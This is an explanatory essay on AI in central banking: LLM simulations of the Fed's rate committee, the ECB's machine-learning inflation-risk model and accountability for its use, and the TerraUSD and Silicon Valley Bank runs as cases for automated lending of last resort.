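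A simulation can also predict the committee's rate correctly while getting individual members' positions wrong. In scenario runs on data from March 2026, the agent for Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, was a dove and one of the two most frequent dissenters in favor of cuts. In July the real Kashkari dissented in favor of an increase, according to Financial Express' *US Fed keeps rates unchanged, but with 3 dissents*. Governor Lisa Cook's agent was also a dove, but Cook voted for an increase in October, as Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision* reports. Inflation had risen since March, which explains part of the error. But a persona describes a member's views at one point in time, and those views may change.

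### Two smaller simulations

*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated the committee's eight meetings in 2018 with a few voting agents, an economist agent that drafted three options and a legal agent that reviewed them. The agents read the Fed staff's confidential economic analysis, which the Fed releases only after five years. MiniFed matched the real decision at six of the eight meetings, while predicting "no change" every time would have matched four. One agent voted the same way as its human counterpart at only three of the eight. The meetings fell well within the period covered by the model's training data.

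Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, replaced named members with three types, such as "Regional Pragmatists" and "Academic Balancers", and tested them on the 16 meetings of 2023–24. The best of three versions got 15 right, and the other two got 14 each. The agents could see Fed officials' published rate projections and the odds implied by futures markets. Traders often know by the day of the meeting what the Fed will do, so a good score partly reflects the traders' forecast. Hou and colleagues list the small sample among their limitations and warn that the results may not hold after a change of political regime.

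### Changing the members and removing the discussion

A simulated committee can meet twice on the same data with different members, which a real committee can't do. Kazinnik and Sinclair wrote a stagflation scenario in which unemployment climbs from 4.3 to 5.4 percent and core inflation stays above 3 percent. Over four meetings, a simulated committee with the actual 2026 members cut the rate by 66 basis points. When four former hawks replaced four of the twelve members, the committee raised the rate by 43 basis points. With four former doves instead, it cut the rate by 124. At the end of the year, the gap between the hawkish and dovish committees' rates was 168 basis points, give or take about 19.

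The paper concludes that appointments matter far more than the choice of chair or the wording of the Fed's legal objective. This comparison overstates the relative effect of appointments, because the gap of 168 basis points between appointing hawks and appointing doves built up over four meetings, while the figures for the chair and the objective are averages for single meetings. At the first meeting the gap was only 37 points, though this was still larger than the other two effects. Replacing Jerome Powell with Warsh as chair moved the rate by about 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and telling the agents to care only about inflation moved it by about 6 points per meeting in 2021–22.

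Changing the simulated committee's objective had only a small effect. A legislature could therefore rewrite an automated committee's legal objective and see little change, because the personas would behave as before. Whoever wrote the personas would have more influence over the interest rate than the legislature. Kazinnik and Sinclair attribute part of the small effect to the Fed's habit of moving gradually, which limits how much any objective can change the rate at one meeting.

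The last experiment removed parts of the meeting. Forecasts without any discussion were as accurate as before, with an error of 8.0 points compared with 8.3 for the full meeting. Removing only the economic round, or only the chair's opening, raised dissent by about 40 percent. In the simulation, then, discussion produces agreement but no new information.

Real committee discussion seems to carry useful information. *Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) measured disagreement that appears in the minutes of Fed meetings but not in the votes. Adding this measure to a forecasting model with 123 economic series improved forecasts of the range of possible growth by 4 to 6 percent. Simulated discussion may be less informative because, as Holm-Hadulla objected, all the simulated members read the same material, so they differ in temperament but not in knowledge. A real Reserve Bank president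 may have spent the previous week talking to employers in her district.

Holm-Hadulla also objects to how the vote is modeled. The simulated members choose only a rate, and because rates lie on a single scale, they can always settle on the median. Real committees also vote on what to say about future rates. At the Fed's April 2026 meeting, three of the four dissenters accepted the rate but objected to wording that hinted at a future cut, according to Newsmax's *Fed Holds Rates at 3.6% Even as 4 Officials Dissent* (2026).

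When a committee decides both the rate and whether to hint at future changes, there may be no median position. Suppose that one member prefers to hold the rate and hint at a cut, then to hold without a hint, then to cut immediately. The second prefers to hold without a hint, then to cut, then to hold with a hint. The third prefers to cut, then to hold with a hint, then to hold without one. Two of the three prefer holding with a hint to holding without one, two prefer holding without a hint to cutting, and two prefer cutting to holding with a hint. Every option loses to another, so the outcome depends on the order in which the chair puts them to the vote. The simulation leaves out this source of the chair's power, which may be one reason the chair matters so little in its results.

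### Imitating policymakers and improving on them

Blockworks' newsletter article *SimFOMC* argued for an all-AI committee. It claimed that a language model that can reliably predict what a person will do in any situation can do that person's job, and that by this measure the simulation is ready to replace the Fed.

The argument fails because the backtest measures distance from what the Fed did, and the Fed can be wrong, so a perfect score would require repeating the Fed's mistakes. In January 2022 the simulated committee chose a rate of 0.42 percent while the Fed stayed near zero, and this counted as one of the simulation's twelve worst errors. Later that year the Fed raised its rate by 75 basis points four times in a row to catch up with inflation. Starting earlier may or may not have been better, but it counts as an error in the backtest either way.

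The simulation doesn't show whether a machine sets policy well, because that would require comparing inflation and employment under the machine's decisions with what would have happened under the committee's. Its economy is the historical record, which doesn't react to the rates that the agents choose. The economies used for the trained rules do respond to the rate, but they are artificial.

The simulation also depends on the real committee, because the personas come from officials' speeches and careers, and each simulated meeting in the backtest starts from the committee's last decision. If the agents took over, there would be no new speeches to keep the personas current as the economy changed. Sinclair raised a version of this point when Diggle and Bartholomew interviewed her for *Can AI simulate the Fed?* (2025), where she called replacing the committee with AI agents "a very scary direction".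 George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* (2026) reports that she prefers to compare the program to a flight simulator. It lets researchers test a new voting rule or a sudden shock without trying it on the country.

### Political pressure, and advisers that read the news

Giving such a program an advisory role avoids the problem of replacing the committee, but another experiment suggests that political pressure could change its advice. Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated the July 2026 meeting under a president who demands a rate of 2.625 percent, one percentage point below the midpoint of the actual target range.

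In one version, only the chair is under pressure, and the program moves the chair's proposal part or all of the way toward the president's demand. This had almost no effect on the rate. The committee settled on 3.81 percent without pressure and 3.80 percent when the chair proposed exactly what the president wanted. Between eight and eleven of the other eleven members voted against the distorted proposals, and the rate reverted to the median.

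In the other version, every member reads about the president's public campaign, which contains no new information about the economy. The final rate was 9.7 basis points lower than under private pressure, give or take 1.9. When the president demanded an increase of a full percentage point instead, the rate was 11.5 basis points higher. Two rewordings of the campaign for a cut gave similar results. The members moved about a tenth of the way toward the president's demand, and no voting rule can remove this shift, because the median has moved.

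These figures depend on how the simulation was designed. The earlier draft by Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) found that pressure hardly moved the rate but produced dissent in 88 percent of simulated meetings. That draft weakened the chair and reduced the penalty for voting for lower rates for members hoping for promotion, so the dissent largely followed from its assumptions about ambition. The 2026 version dropped those incentives, and public pressure no longer changed the number of dissents. The simulated rate levels are also unreliable, with an error larger than the effect of the campaign. The backtest's scoring would count the unpressured 3.81 percent as an increase, but the real committee held in July and did not raise the rate until September.

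Real officials can also resist political pressure. President Trump had been trying to remove Cook from the Fed when she voted for a rate increase in October 2026, against his wishes, as The Business Times' *After Fed's expected hold on rates, Warsh paints sanguine picture* reports. It was her first dissent, according to Geo News' *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook* (2026). One vote doesn't refute an average, and nobody knows how she would have voted if he had not tried to remove her.

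The result matters more for AI advisers than for the Fed's current members. An adviser built on a language model would read the news as part of its work, as these agents do, so a strong enough media campaign could shift its advice without anyone lobbying an official. Human staff also read the news, but their errors are less correlated. The twelve agents shifted together and moved closer to one another, so adding more of them would make the biased advice look more certain.

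A central bank could measure the shift by running its adviser on the same data with and without the political coverage and comparing the answers. Removing the coverage permanently would be a cruder fix, since news of a tariff is both political and economic. Kazinnik and Sinclair think the shift happens because the president's demand gives members a focal point. GPT-4o may instead drift toward any prominent number in its prompt, in which case a bank's published forecast or a columnist's guess would shift the advice just as much.

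## The European Central Bank's machine-learning model of inflation risk

Since the end of 2022, the ECB has used a machine-learning model in preparing its real decisions, whereas the simulated Fed committee is only a research tool. The model estimates how likely inflation is to come in above or below what the bank's economists expect, but it doesn't choose a rate. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026), a post by four of those economists on the ECB's blog on April 21, 2026, describes the model's record.

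ECB staff and the national central banks publish a projection of the most likely path of inflation each quarter. If the projection is 2 percent, the best policy may depend on whether inflation is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5 percent, or could reach 4 percent but is unlikely to fall to 1 percent. The ECB's older models are poor at showing such lopsided risks because most are linear, so doubling a rise in costs doubles its predicted effect on prices. But according to the ECB's research bulletin, firms may change prices much faster, and by proportionately more, after a large shock than after a small one.

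### From 60 indicators to a probability

The model is a quantile regression forest, a method dating from 2006. In *Density forecasts of inflation*, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes adapt it to euro-area inflation, using 60 indicators of inflation expectations, cost pressures, economic activity and financial conditions.

1. *Pair causes with outcomes.* Each past month's indicators go with the inflation that followed over the next 3, 6, 9 or 12 months.
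2. *Grow a tree.* The program splits the past months into two groups with a question such as whether firms' selling-price expectations were above some level, and picks the question that best separates high inflation from low. It splits each group again, and stops when further splits no longer help or would leave fewer than ten observations in a group. The final groups are the tree's leaves.
3. *Grow 500 trees.* Each tree gets a random resample of the data and considers only a random third of the indicators at each split. The trees therefore make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.
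4. *Place the present.* The latest indicators lead down each tree to one leaf, which holds past months that resembled today by that tree's questions. The inflation that followed those months, pooled over the 500 trees, gives a range of outcomes with a probability for each part of it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten past months resemble the present equally well, and that inflation afterwards was 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9 percent. If the staff projection is 2.1 percent, eight of the ten outcomes are higher, so the model estimates an 80 percent chance of inflation above the projection. The ECB's charts show the band between the 16th and 84th percentiles, which should contain the outcome about two times in three. If a staff projection is at the bottom edge of that band, the model estimates an 84 percent chance that it is too low.

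The forest builds its forecasts from past outcomes, so it can't by itself produce an inflation rate higher than any in its data. Lenza and colleagues fit a smooth, possibly lopsided curve to the results, which leaves some probability beyond the historical extremes, but the amount depends largely on the curve. The ECB adopted the model just after euro-area inflation had peaked above 10 percent, so the forest has not been tested in live use on a surge of that size.

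### How well it forecasts

Lenza and colleagues tested the forest against an average of 500 linear models, a survey of professional forecasters and the staff projections, using about twenty years of inflation data ending in December 2022. It was competitive with all of them, though its margin over the linear models was small. It did better on core inflation, which excludes energy and food, than on headline inflation. It did badly during and after the financial crisis of 2007–09 and well in the long period of low inflation before the pandemic.

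The model forecast best up to six months ahead and did less well against the linear models and the survey at longer horizons. This limits its usefulness to a central bank, because rate changes work slowly and can barely affect inflation over the next six months. The forecasts still help, because a lasting overshoot tends to appear first in the near-term figures. But they are weak evidence on whether an overshoot will last, which matters because the ECB aims for stable prices over the medium term.

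The 2025 results are encouraging but cover only four quarters. In the second and fourth quarters, the forest's band lay mostly or entirely above the staff projections for core inflation, and inflation came in 0.2 percentage points above them. In the other two quarters, the projections were nearer the middle of the band and turned out more accurate. If each of the two warnings had a 50% chance of being right, both would be right one time in four. The forest also had newer data than the staff projections for some of its forecasts. For the first quarter of 2025, staff ran it on October 17 and November 29, 2024, and again on January 28, 2025. The published projection used information up to November 29, so the first two runs had the same data or older data, and the third had newer data.

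### When the output reaches the Governing Council

The Governing Council, made up of the ECB's six-member board and the heads of the euro area's national central banks, votes on rates. Those three runs were timed closely to its meetings on October 17, December 12 and January 30. Before each vote, staff economists use the model's output in the short-term inflation forecast and in their assessment of the risks around the projection, and they could discount it. Arce and colleagues don't say whether Council members see the forest's own band or only the staff's account of it. At least one member, ECB chief economist Philip Lane, knows the model well and discussed its results in a speech in Washington in February 2024.

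The Council meets eight times a year and gets new projections at only four of those meetings. At the other four, an updated forest may provide the most recent estimate of future inflation, and it probably has the most influence then.

The forest takes statistical series as inputs, not news. A president's campaign for lower rates, which influenced the simulated Fed committee, could affect the forest's estimates only by first changing one of those series, such as inflation expectations.

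### What other central banks use

Inflation forecasting is a common use of AI at central banks in Asia and the Pacific. For *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), the SEACEN Centre, a research and training body for the region's central banks, surveyed 33 institutions, and 19 replied. Seventeen said they actively used AI tools, and nine used them to forecast inflation. Eighteen reported using AI for economic analysis and forecasting, one more than reported actively using AI, so some answers probably describe pilots or plans. The 14 that didn't reply may well use it less.

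Adoption looks much shallower in other surveys. Sixty-one percent of central banks said that AI did not yet support their operations in any meaningful way, according to *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) by the central-banking think tank OMFIF. The gap with the SEACEN survey is smaller than it seems, because OMFIF's survey covers how central banks invest their foreign-currency holdings, and only five of the nineteen SEACEN respondents use AI for that. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, two in ten regulators reported advanced adoption, less than half the rate among financial firms, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

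In the Cambridge survey, 69 percent of respondents relied on OpenAI, just over half used Google's models, and a little more than a third used Anthropic's. Those figures combine 130 central banks and other authorities with hundreds of financial firms and AI vendors. Among the firms the OpenAI share was 76 percent, so it must be lower among some of the others. Cova's *AI readiness in central banks* (2026), a BIS survey published on October 28, covered only central banks and found OpenAI's models the most popular, according to the *Artificial intelligence* news page of the trade publication Central Banking. Sixteen of the nineteen SEACEN respondents named dependence on outside suppliers as a risk, and one is building its own language-model system partly for that reason.

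Supplier dependence is a minor concern for the ECB's forest model. Its designers used a published method with mostly standard settings, so the bank can store the program with its data and rerun any forecast years later. A central bank that rents a language model may lose this ability if the supplier changes or retires the model.

Central Banking reported in 2026 that the Bank of England is using a language model to review the minutes of its meetings. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has "mixed feelings" about AI in communications. The review comes after the vote, but traders search the minutes for hints about the next vote, so a change of wording can move market rates.

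### Who says that people must decide

Among named central banks, the ECB has the clearest position. It stressed in 2024 that humans must remain firmly in control. In Rome that July, Piero Cipollone, a member of its board, said that technology would change the bank's economic analysis but had not fundamentally changed its approach to monetary policy, according to Agence Europe's *Piero Cipollone believes that AI presents both potential and risks for economy*. Cingari (2026) reports in *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* that Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, has said that technology should serve people. That is a weaker commitment, since a machine that set rates well would serve people too. An unnamed central bank said more bluntly in OMFIF's survey that decisions "must remain with people", according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*.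 SEACEN's respondents also listed keeping human decision-making central as a safeguard.

Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, doubts that such promises settle much. Her argument, published on October 15, is that a model can shape a decision without making it. A program that sorts millions of data points has little effect on policy, but one that produces forecasts or scenarios affects which risks officials discuss, while every formal power stays with them. A human in the loop helps only if that person can understand the output, question it and reject it. An algorithm can't defend a rate decision to the European Parliament, to which the ECB answers, or take the blame for a mistake. If officials can't explain the evidence either, the ECB remains formally responsible for decisions whose reasons nobody can give. She concludes that accountability should begin with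 the evidence and follow the AI's influence wherever it goes. Where AI has played a material part in an analysis, the institution should be able to reconstruct:

- what the system produced;
- who reviewed the output;
- what limitations they identified;
- whether anyone questioned or overrode the result;
- who finally took responsibility for using it.

This goes further than an inventory of AI tools and a system for reporting incidents, two of the steps in an earlier BIS report on governing AI, which Altiorem's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* summarizes. An inventory would show that the ECB has a forest model, but if staff ignored a sound warning from it, that would not lead to an incident report.

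Arce and colleagues have published the forest's output for the second quarter of 2025, and Lenza and colleagues have described the model's general limitations. The staff projection stayed near or below the bottom of the model's band, so the staff evidently didn't just copy the model. The blog post doesn't identify who weighed the warning or explain why the projection stayed where it was. The ECB may have this on file, which would satisfy Mustacchi, who doesn't ask for every output to be public.

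### Old models and new ones

Mustacchi acknowledges that central banks relied on models long before machine learning, and sees the change in the speed, scale and variety of the information that models now process. People also have to check machine-learning models differently. An economist can argue that the number linking wages to inflation in a linear model is too high, but a forest of 500 trees has no such number. Staff can instead estimate each indicator's contribution by averaging how much the forecast changes when they add it to different sets of the others. They used this method to trace the 2025 revisions to core inflation mainly to wages and selling-price expectations. They can also list the past months that weigh most in a forecast. A Council member who learned that a forecast relied heavily on the 2008 oil shock could reasonably object that current conditions are different.

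ECB economists have always adjusted the output of their linear models by judgment, which cannot be rerun. Lenza and colleagues found that the forest and the staff projections tended to depart from linear forecasts in the same direction, although the staff's models were overwhelmingly linear. They infer that the staff's judgment was already adding a mild non-linearity. If so, the forest makes explicit part of what economists used to do in their heads, and the ECB can reconstruct more of that part than before. Mustacchi's worry seems much better founded for a rented language model that summarizes evidence or drafts scenarios.

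Staff can still consider information that the forest lacks, such as news of a coming sales-tax increase or a war. Arce and colleagues suggest in a footnote that models like theirs may reduce the need for expert judgment, especially where it makes up for the limits of older models. Relying less on judgment would save work but weaken the main check on the forest. The ECB surveys its staff about the risks to inflation. Their answers could remain a separate opinion if they gave them before seeing the forest's band; otherwise, many would probably move their answers toward it.

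### Whether to publish the record

Publishing a record of who overrode the model could make officials less candid. An economist who rejects the forest's warning and turns out wrong has her name beside the mistake, but if she accepts a bad forecast she can blame the forest. Agreeing with it would be safer, so overrides would become rare regardless of its accuracy. Some evidence comes from the Fed, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its rate meetings after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the meetings before and after that decision. Less experienced members came better prepared but also conformed more, and the economists judged that, on balance, the preparation mattered more. Transcripts record what members say in front of one another, though, whereas a log of overrides would expose junior staff, who have much less protection.

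Publishing the model's output is easier to defend than publishing the reviewers' names. The ECB has already published the output for 2025, some months later, so outsiders can now compare the model's forecasts with the staff's. Publishing it before a meeting would be riskier, because traders might take a high band as a hint of a rate increase and push up market rates before the Council had discussed anything. The ECB could give the notes on who reviewed what to auditors, and to the European Parliament on request, and remove the names from any public version.

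## Stopping a run: TerraUSD in 2022 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Officials facing a run have hours to act, whereas ECB staff have weeks to weigh a forecast and the Governing Council can correct a poor decision at its next meeting. Every depositor who expects the others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first, even if she thinks the bank is sound. The lender of last resort can end the run, but officials must first decide that the bank should get the money. A program could lend much sooner if somebody had written its conditions beforehand.

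Two runs give some evidence on the choice. In May 2022 holders of TerraUSD, a digital coin meant to be worth one dollar, ran on a system that relied mainly on a program. In March 2023 depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank in California, and American officials spent a weekend deciding what to do.

### A dollar's worth of Luna

Terraform Labs, which Do Kwon and Daniel Shin founded in 2018, built TerraUSD on its own blockchain, Terra. Issuers of the largest dollar coins hold Treasury bills or similar assets to back the coins' price. TerraUSD relied instead on a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically. The contract let anyone swap one TerraUSD for one dollar's worth of Luna, Terra's own cryptocurrency, or the reverse. It destroyed the coins it took in and created the coins it paid out. An oracle, a service that feeds outside data to a smart contract,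 supplied Luna's price every 30 seconds.

If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy a coin, exchange it for a dollar's worth of Luna, sell the Luna and keep two cents. Enough traders doing this would push the price back to a dollar.

The weakness is that redeeming the same amount of TerraUSD creates more Luna as Luna's price falls. Redeeming 1 billion TerraUSD creates 12.5 million new Luna when Luna costs $80, but 10 billion when it costs 10 cents. Fewer than 1 billion Luna existed before the run. The redemption adds a few percent to that supply at $80 and multiplies it more than tenfold at 10 cents. Most people who redeem want dollars, so they sell the new Luna, which lowers its price and makes the next redemption create even more.

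Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023) point out in *Anatomy of a Run* that this spiral isn't inevitable. If investors had understood that every TerraUSD was a claim on Luna, they would already have priced in the dilution, and a redemption wouldn't have lowered Luna's price. But discussions on social media suggest that many people valued Luna with little regard for how much TerraUSD existed, and took it as the warning sign when Luna's total value fell to that of TerraUSD.

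The designers had also guarded against manipulation, in a way that discouraged rapid redemption. Without a safeguard, a trader could have sold Luna on exchanges to push its price down, redeemed a large amount of TerraUSD for Luna at that low price, bought more Luna to push the price back up, and exchanged her Luna for more TerraUSD than she started with. The contract therefore charged a fee that rose once redemptions passed a daily limit, which was $293 million from February 2022. By May, 18.5 billion TerraUSD were outstanding, and redeeming them all at $293 million a day would have taken about two months.

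Most TerraUSD holders bought the coin for the interest. Anchor, a savings program on the Terra blockchain, paid 19.5 percent a year on TerraUSD, while comparable programs paid 2 to 3 percent on other dollar-pegged coins. Anchor held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion TerraUSD coins. Borrowers' payments never covered the interest, and by April 2022 the subsidy that made up the difference had reached $6 million a day.

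### The run of May 2022

| Date | Events | Price of TerraUSD |
|---|---|---|
| May 7 | Two large holders withdraw nearly 400 million coins from Anchor and sell much of it; Terraform's trading programs buy | Falls to about $0.975, recovers to $0.995 |
| May 8–9 | Terraform and its reserve foundation keep buying; on the evening of May 9, Luna's total value falls to that of TerraUSD | Close to $1, then $0.75 |
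| May 10–12 | Kwon backs a plan for faster redemptions; Luna has lost almost 99 percent by May 12 | Between $0.20 and $0.90 |
| May 13 | Terra halts its blockchain, and the exchange Binance suspends trading in Luna | Below $0.20 |

During the week, holders redeemed 7.42 billion TerraUSD, about 40 percent of the total. Luna's supply grew to 5.89 trillion, and its price fell to about a millionth of a dollar. The collapse wiped out $50 billion in market value.

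Kwon's plan of May 11 would have raised the daily limit roughly fourfold. A higher limit let people leave on better terms but also created Luna faster. According to *Hourly Data Reveals Terra's Downfall*, TerraUSD rose to 80 cents after the announcement, and then traders took the plan as a sign that Terra was finished.

The power to override the contract was at risk because each Luna carried one vote on how the network ran. Anyone who redeemed TerraUSD when Luna's price was near its lowest received an enormous number of votes, and Terraform redeemed a large amount itself to keep control. *Investigating shocking events in the Ethereum stablecoin ecosystem* (2024) dates the halt to May 13. The halt stopped the contract, but by then Luna was nearly worthless.

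That study repeats the speculation that the run was an attack by traders who had bet on a fall in Bitcoin. Liu and colleagues think that manipulation by a single outsider is unlikely. Depositors had been leaving Anchor since April, when Luna's price was already falling. On May 7 the second large holder moved 175 million coins to another blockchain around noon but did not sell until that night, after others had begun.

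### Who left first

Terra's blockchain recorded every transfer, so Liu and colleagues could follow each address through the run. They grouped the addresses by how much each held in Anchor on May 6.

| Deposit before the run | Behavior | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 million | Withdrew almost everything by the end of May 12 | 26% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Started almost two days later; about half still there on May 12 | 60% |
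| Under 1,000 | Kept adding money until May 10 | 76% |

Addresses that had traded on several exchanges or moved coins between blockchains lost less than others of similar size. Older addresses lost more, perhaps because their owners had seen TerraUSD recover before. *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash* (Uhlig, 2022) used a different method and reached the compatible result that most holders waited to redeem until a suspension had become rather likely.

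Everyone could see the same prices and large withdrawals. Small holders either didn't watch or misread what they saw, and some bought more because the coin looked cheap. The right to redeem helped few of them. Holders redeemed at most 700 million of the 12 billion TerraUSD in Anchor through the contract, because the fee and the uncertain price of Luna made selling on an exchange look safer.

Long-time holders remembered the recovery of May 2021, after Luna had fallen from $16 to $4 and TerraUSD had lost 10 percent. Terraform made nearly all the redemptions itself and presumably kept the Luna. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleges that the trading firm Jump also bought more than 62 million TerraUSD, in return for Luna from Terraform at 40 cents each. The public did not know this and took the recovery as evidence that the system was stable.

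People had rescued the contract in 2021, with Terraform acting as lender of last resort. A year later there were several times as many coins, and the $2.5 billion that Terraform and its foundation spent would have covered about a seventh of them. A central bank doesn't face that limit, because it can create the money that depositors want to withdraw. Terraform could create only Luna, which holders wanted to sell. This difference probably matters more to the outcome than whether a program or a committee was in charge.

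### Silicon Valley Bank's last two days

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds, mostly government-backed. Such bonds are almost certain to pay in full, but their market price falls when interest rates rise, as rates did in 2022. MUFG (2023), a Japanese bank, put the end-of-2022 paper losses on the bonds Silicon Valley Bank meant to hold to maturity at more than $15 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had $11.8 billion of tangible common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Accounting rules let it value those bonds at cost, so the losses did not reduce its reported capital.

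According to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank announced on March 8, 2023, that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were not federally insured. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and the bank told supervisors that it expected withdrawals of over $100 billion more the next day. The actual and expected withdrawals together equaled about four-fifths of its deposits.

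The Fed's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral, was already available to Silicon Valley Bank, but the bank had no workable plan for borrowing in an emergency. Fed staff worked through the night to help it pledge as much as possible, according to testimony by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, that Rappler reported. The bank still could not find enough cash or collateral in time, and California's regulator closed it on the morning of March 10.

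A second bank, Signature, failed on Sunday, March 12. That day the government protected all depositors at both banks, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. The Fed also opened an emergency lending facility (Mortgage Professional America, *Fed calls for shakeup of banking rules after SVB failure*). It lent to other banks for up to a year and valued their bonds at face value instead of the lower market price.

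### What officials had to judge

Walter Bagehot's classic advice to a lender of last resort, in *Lombard Street* (1873), was to lend freely, at a high interest rate, against good collateral. Textbooks add that the borrower should be solvent. Officials could not simply apply this advice that weekend and had to make three judgments.

Whether Silicon Valley Bank was solvent depended on how its bonds were valued. Its reported capital was 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets, against an average of 10 percent at large American banks. At market prices, however, the losses on its bonds exceeded its tangible equity. The bonds would eventually have paid in full, but the bank could wait for that only if it kept its deposits, so its solvency also depended on whether the run stopped. A program would have needed a single definition of solvency, and the choice of definition would have determined whether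 it classed the bank as solvent.

Signature's failure and signs of stress elsewhere suggested that the run would spread. Fortune (2023) reports that Martin Gruenberg, then chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, told senators he thought "there would have been a contagion" without the rescue. He had voted for the rescue, and his claim can't be tested.

The ten largest depositors had $13.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank, and the streaming company Roku alone had about $500 million. Officials protected all depositors, left shareholders with their losses, and planned to recover the insurance fund's costs for uninsured deposits through a levy on other banks. Economics can't settle whether this division of losses was fair.

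By law, protecting uninsured depositors required votes by the boards of the FDIC and the Fed, and a decision by the Treasury secretary in consultation with the president. Both boards voted unanimously (FDIC, 2023). The public therefore knows who was responsible, but it knows less about their reasoning, partly because the Fed's review, according to its *Preface* (2023), does not cover the closure or the rescue.

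Supervisors' discretion had worked badly before the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Examiners identified weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were still preparing to downgrade its rating when it failed. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls the supervisors' approach "too deliberative". An automatic rule that required action once paper losses passed a set share of capital might have forced the bank to raise money a year earlier, when doing so was easier.

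### Would AI make runs worse?

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI in private finance will make crises faster and more severe. In their model, each investor chooses to run or stay without knowing what the others will do. The system has some resilience, the share of investors whose exit it can survive. A crisis happens whenever resilience is below this threshold:

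threshold = (c / b) × [(1 − m) × p + m]

Here c is the cost of staying invested, b is the payoff if no crisis comes, m is the share of investors that are AI systems, and p is the chance that a person who tries to leave gets out in time. AI systems that try to leave always get out in time.

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The threshold is 0.30 when all investors are human and 0.40 when half are AI. A system that can survive the exit of 35 percent of its investors is therefore safe in the first case but collapses in the second.

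Danielsson and Uthemann add two other mechanisms. AI systems judge an institution's condition more precisely, which doesn't change the threshold for a run but makes runs more complete, since fewer investors stay by mistake. AI systems also tend to use similar data and models, which helps them coordinate without communicating, so expectations alone can make a run possible. Danielsson and Uthemann predict smaller price swings on ordinary days but worse extremes.

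The result about speed depends on the gap between p and 1. If people get out in time 95 percent of the time, making half of the investors AI raises the threshold only from 0.475 to about 0.49. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $40 billion in a day without AI agents, so the gap may already be small for large corporate depositors. It is wider for small savers, as it was in the Terra run, but addresses with 1,000 to 10,000 TerraUSD held only about 2 percent of Anchor's deposits. Software that watched the market for them would have affected who lost money more than the speed of the run. Small savers hold far more of the money in an ordinary retail bank, but deposit insurance gives most of them little reason to run.

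There have been few experiments. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated March 2023 with language models as depositors who learned of trouble through a social network. Depositors withdrew 40 percent of deposits from the simulated First Republic, which failed, as the real bank did that May, while a stronger regional bank lost 6 percent and survived. Uninsured depositors ran more than insured ones. For Silicon Valley Bank, one standard theory predicts withdrawals of either 24 or 100 percent, and another predicts more than 99 percent. The simulation's pattern fell between the two theories.

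These results support the simulation as a model of gradual, partial runs, but they are weaker evidence about how AI agents would handle their owners' money, because the language models represent people. The simulation was also set to limit the spread of distress to safe banks, so the regional bank's survival was partly assumed. And the models may have been trained on accounts of how March 2023 ended, as GPT-4o was on the Fed's past decisions. The experiment by Anand and colleagues, which found reinforcement learners more prone to run-like behavior than language models, bears more directly on the prediction.

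### Lending that starts by itself

If a run takes minutes, officials can't spend a weekend in meetings. Danielsson and Uthemann propose linking the authorities' AI to that of private firms. An authority's system would query the firms' systems about how they would respond to an intervention, combine the answers, send the result back and repeat the process. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, more slowly and in fewer rounds.

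The proposed triggered facilities could prevent some runs as well as stop them. If every trading system knows that the central bank will step in when prices fall by 10 percent, a strategy that profits only after a fall of 20 percent is pointless. Deposit insurance already works on this principle, since no official has to decide whether to repay a small saver. It failed to calm Silicon Valley Bank's depositors because it covered only a small share of their deposits.

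The oldest objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A bank that knows exactly when the Fed will lend against its bonds at face value can buy more long-term bonds and keep less cash. Central banks have often been vague about their intentions partly for this reason, and publishing a trigger removes that vagueness. But discretion creates moral hazard too. Gruenberg said that covering all depositors had "implications for the entire system", according to Axios' *Key takeaways from first major Silicon Valley Bank collapse hearing* (2023). Large depositors may now expect the same treatment next time, and they pay nothing for it. If a facility is agreed in advance, the central bank can at least charge for the protection. Australia's central bank did this for some years, charging an annual fee for a guaranteed right to borrow.

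Firms could also learn to exploit the trigger. Suppose that cheap loans start when a bank loses 20 percent of its deposits in a day. A bank that has lost 17 percent could ask friendly clients to move their money out overnight so that it qualifies. Danielsson and Uthemann concede that trading halts, which have contained simple high-frequency programs, may fail against AI that anticipates the rule and works around it across several markets. Safeguards against manipulation can also harm honest customers, as Terra's rising fee did by trapping honest holders.

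An AI system would also have few past crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann add that it can't learn from past data how future officials will react, because the officials themselves don't yet know. They expect AI to be least reliable when the stakes are highest. A fixed trigger needs no training, but whoever writes it still has to guess what the next crisis will look like.

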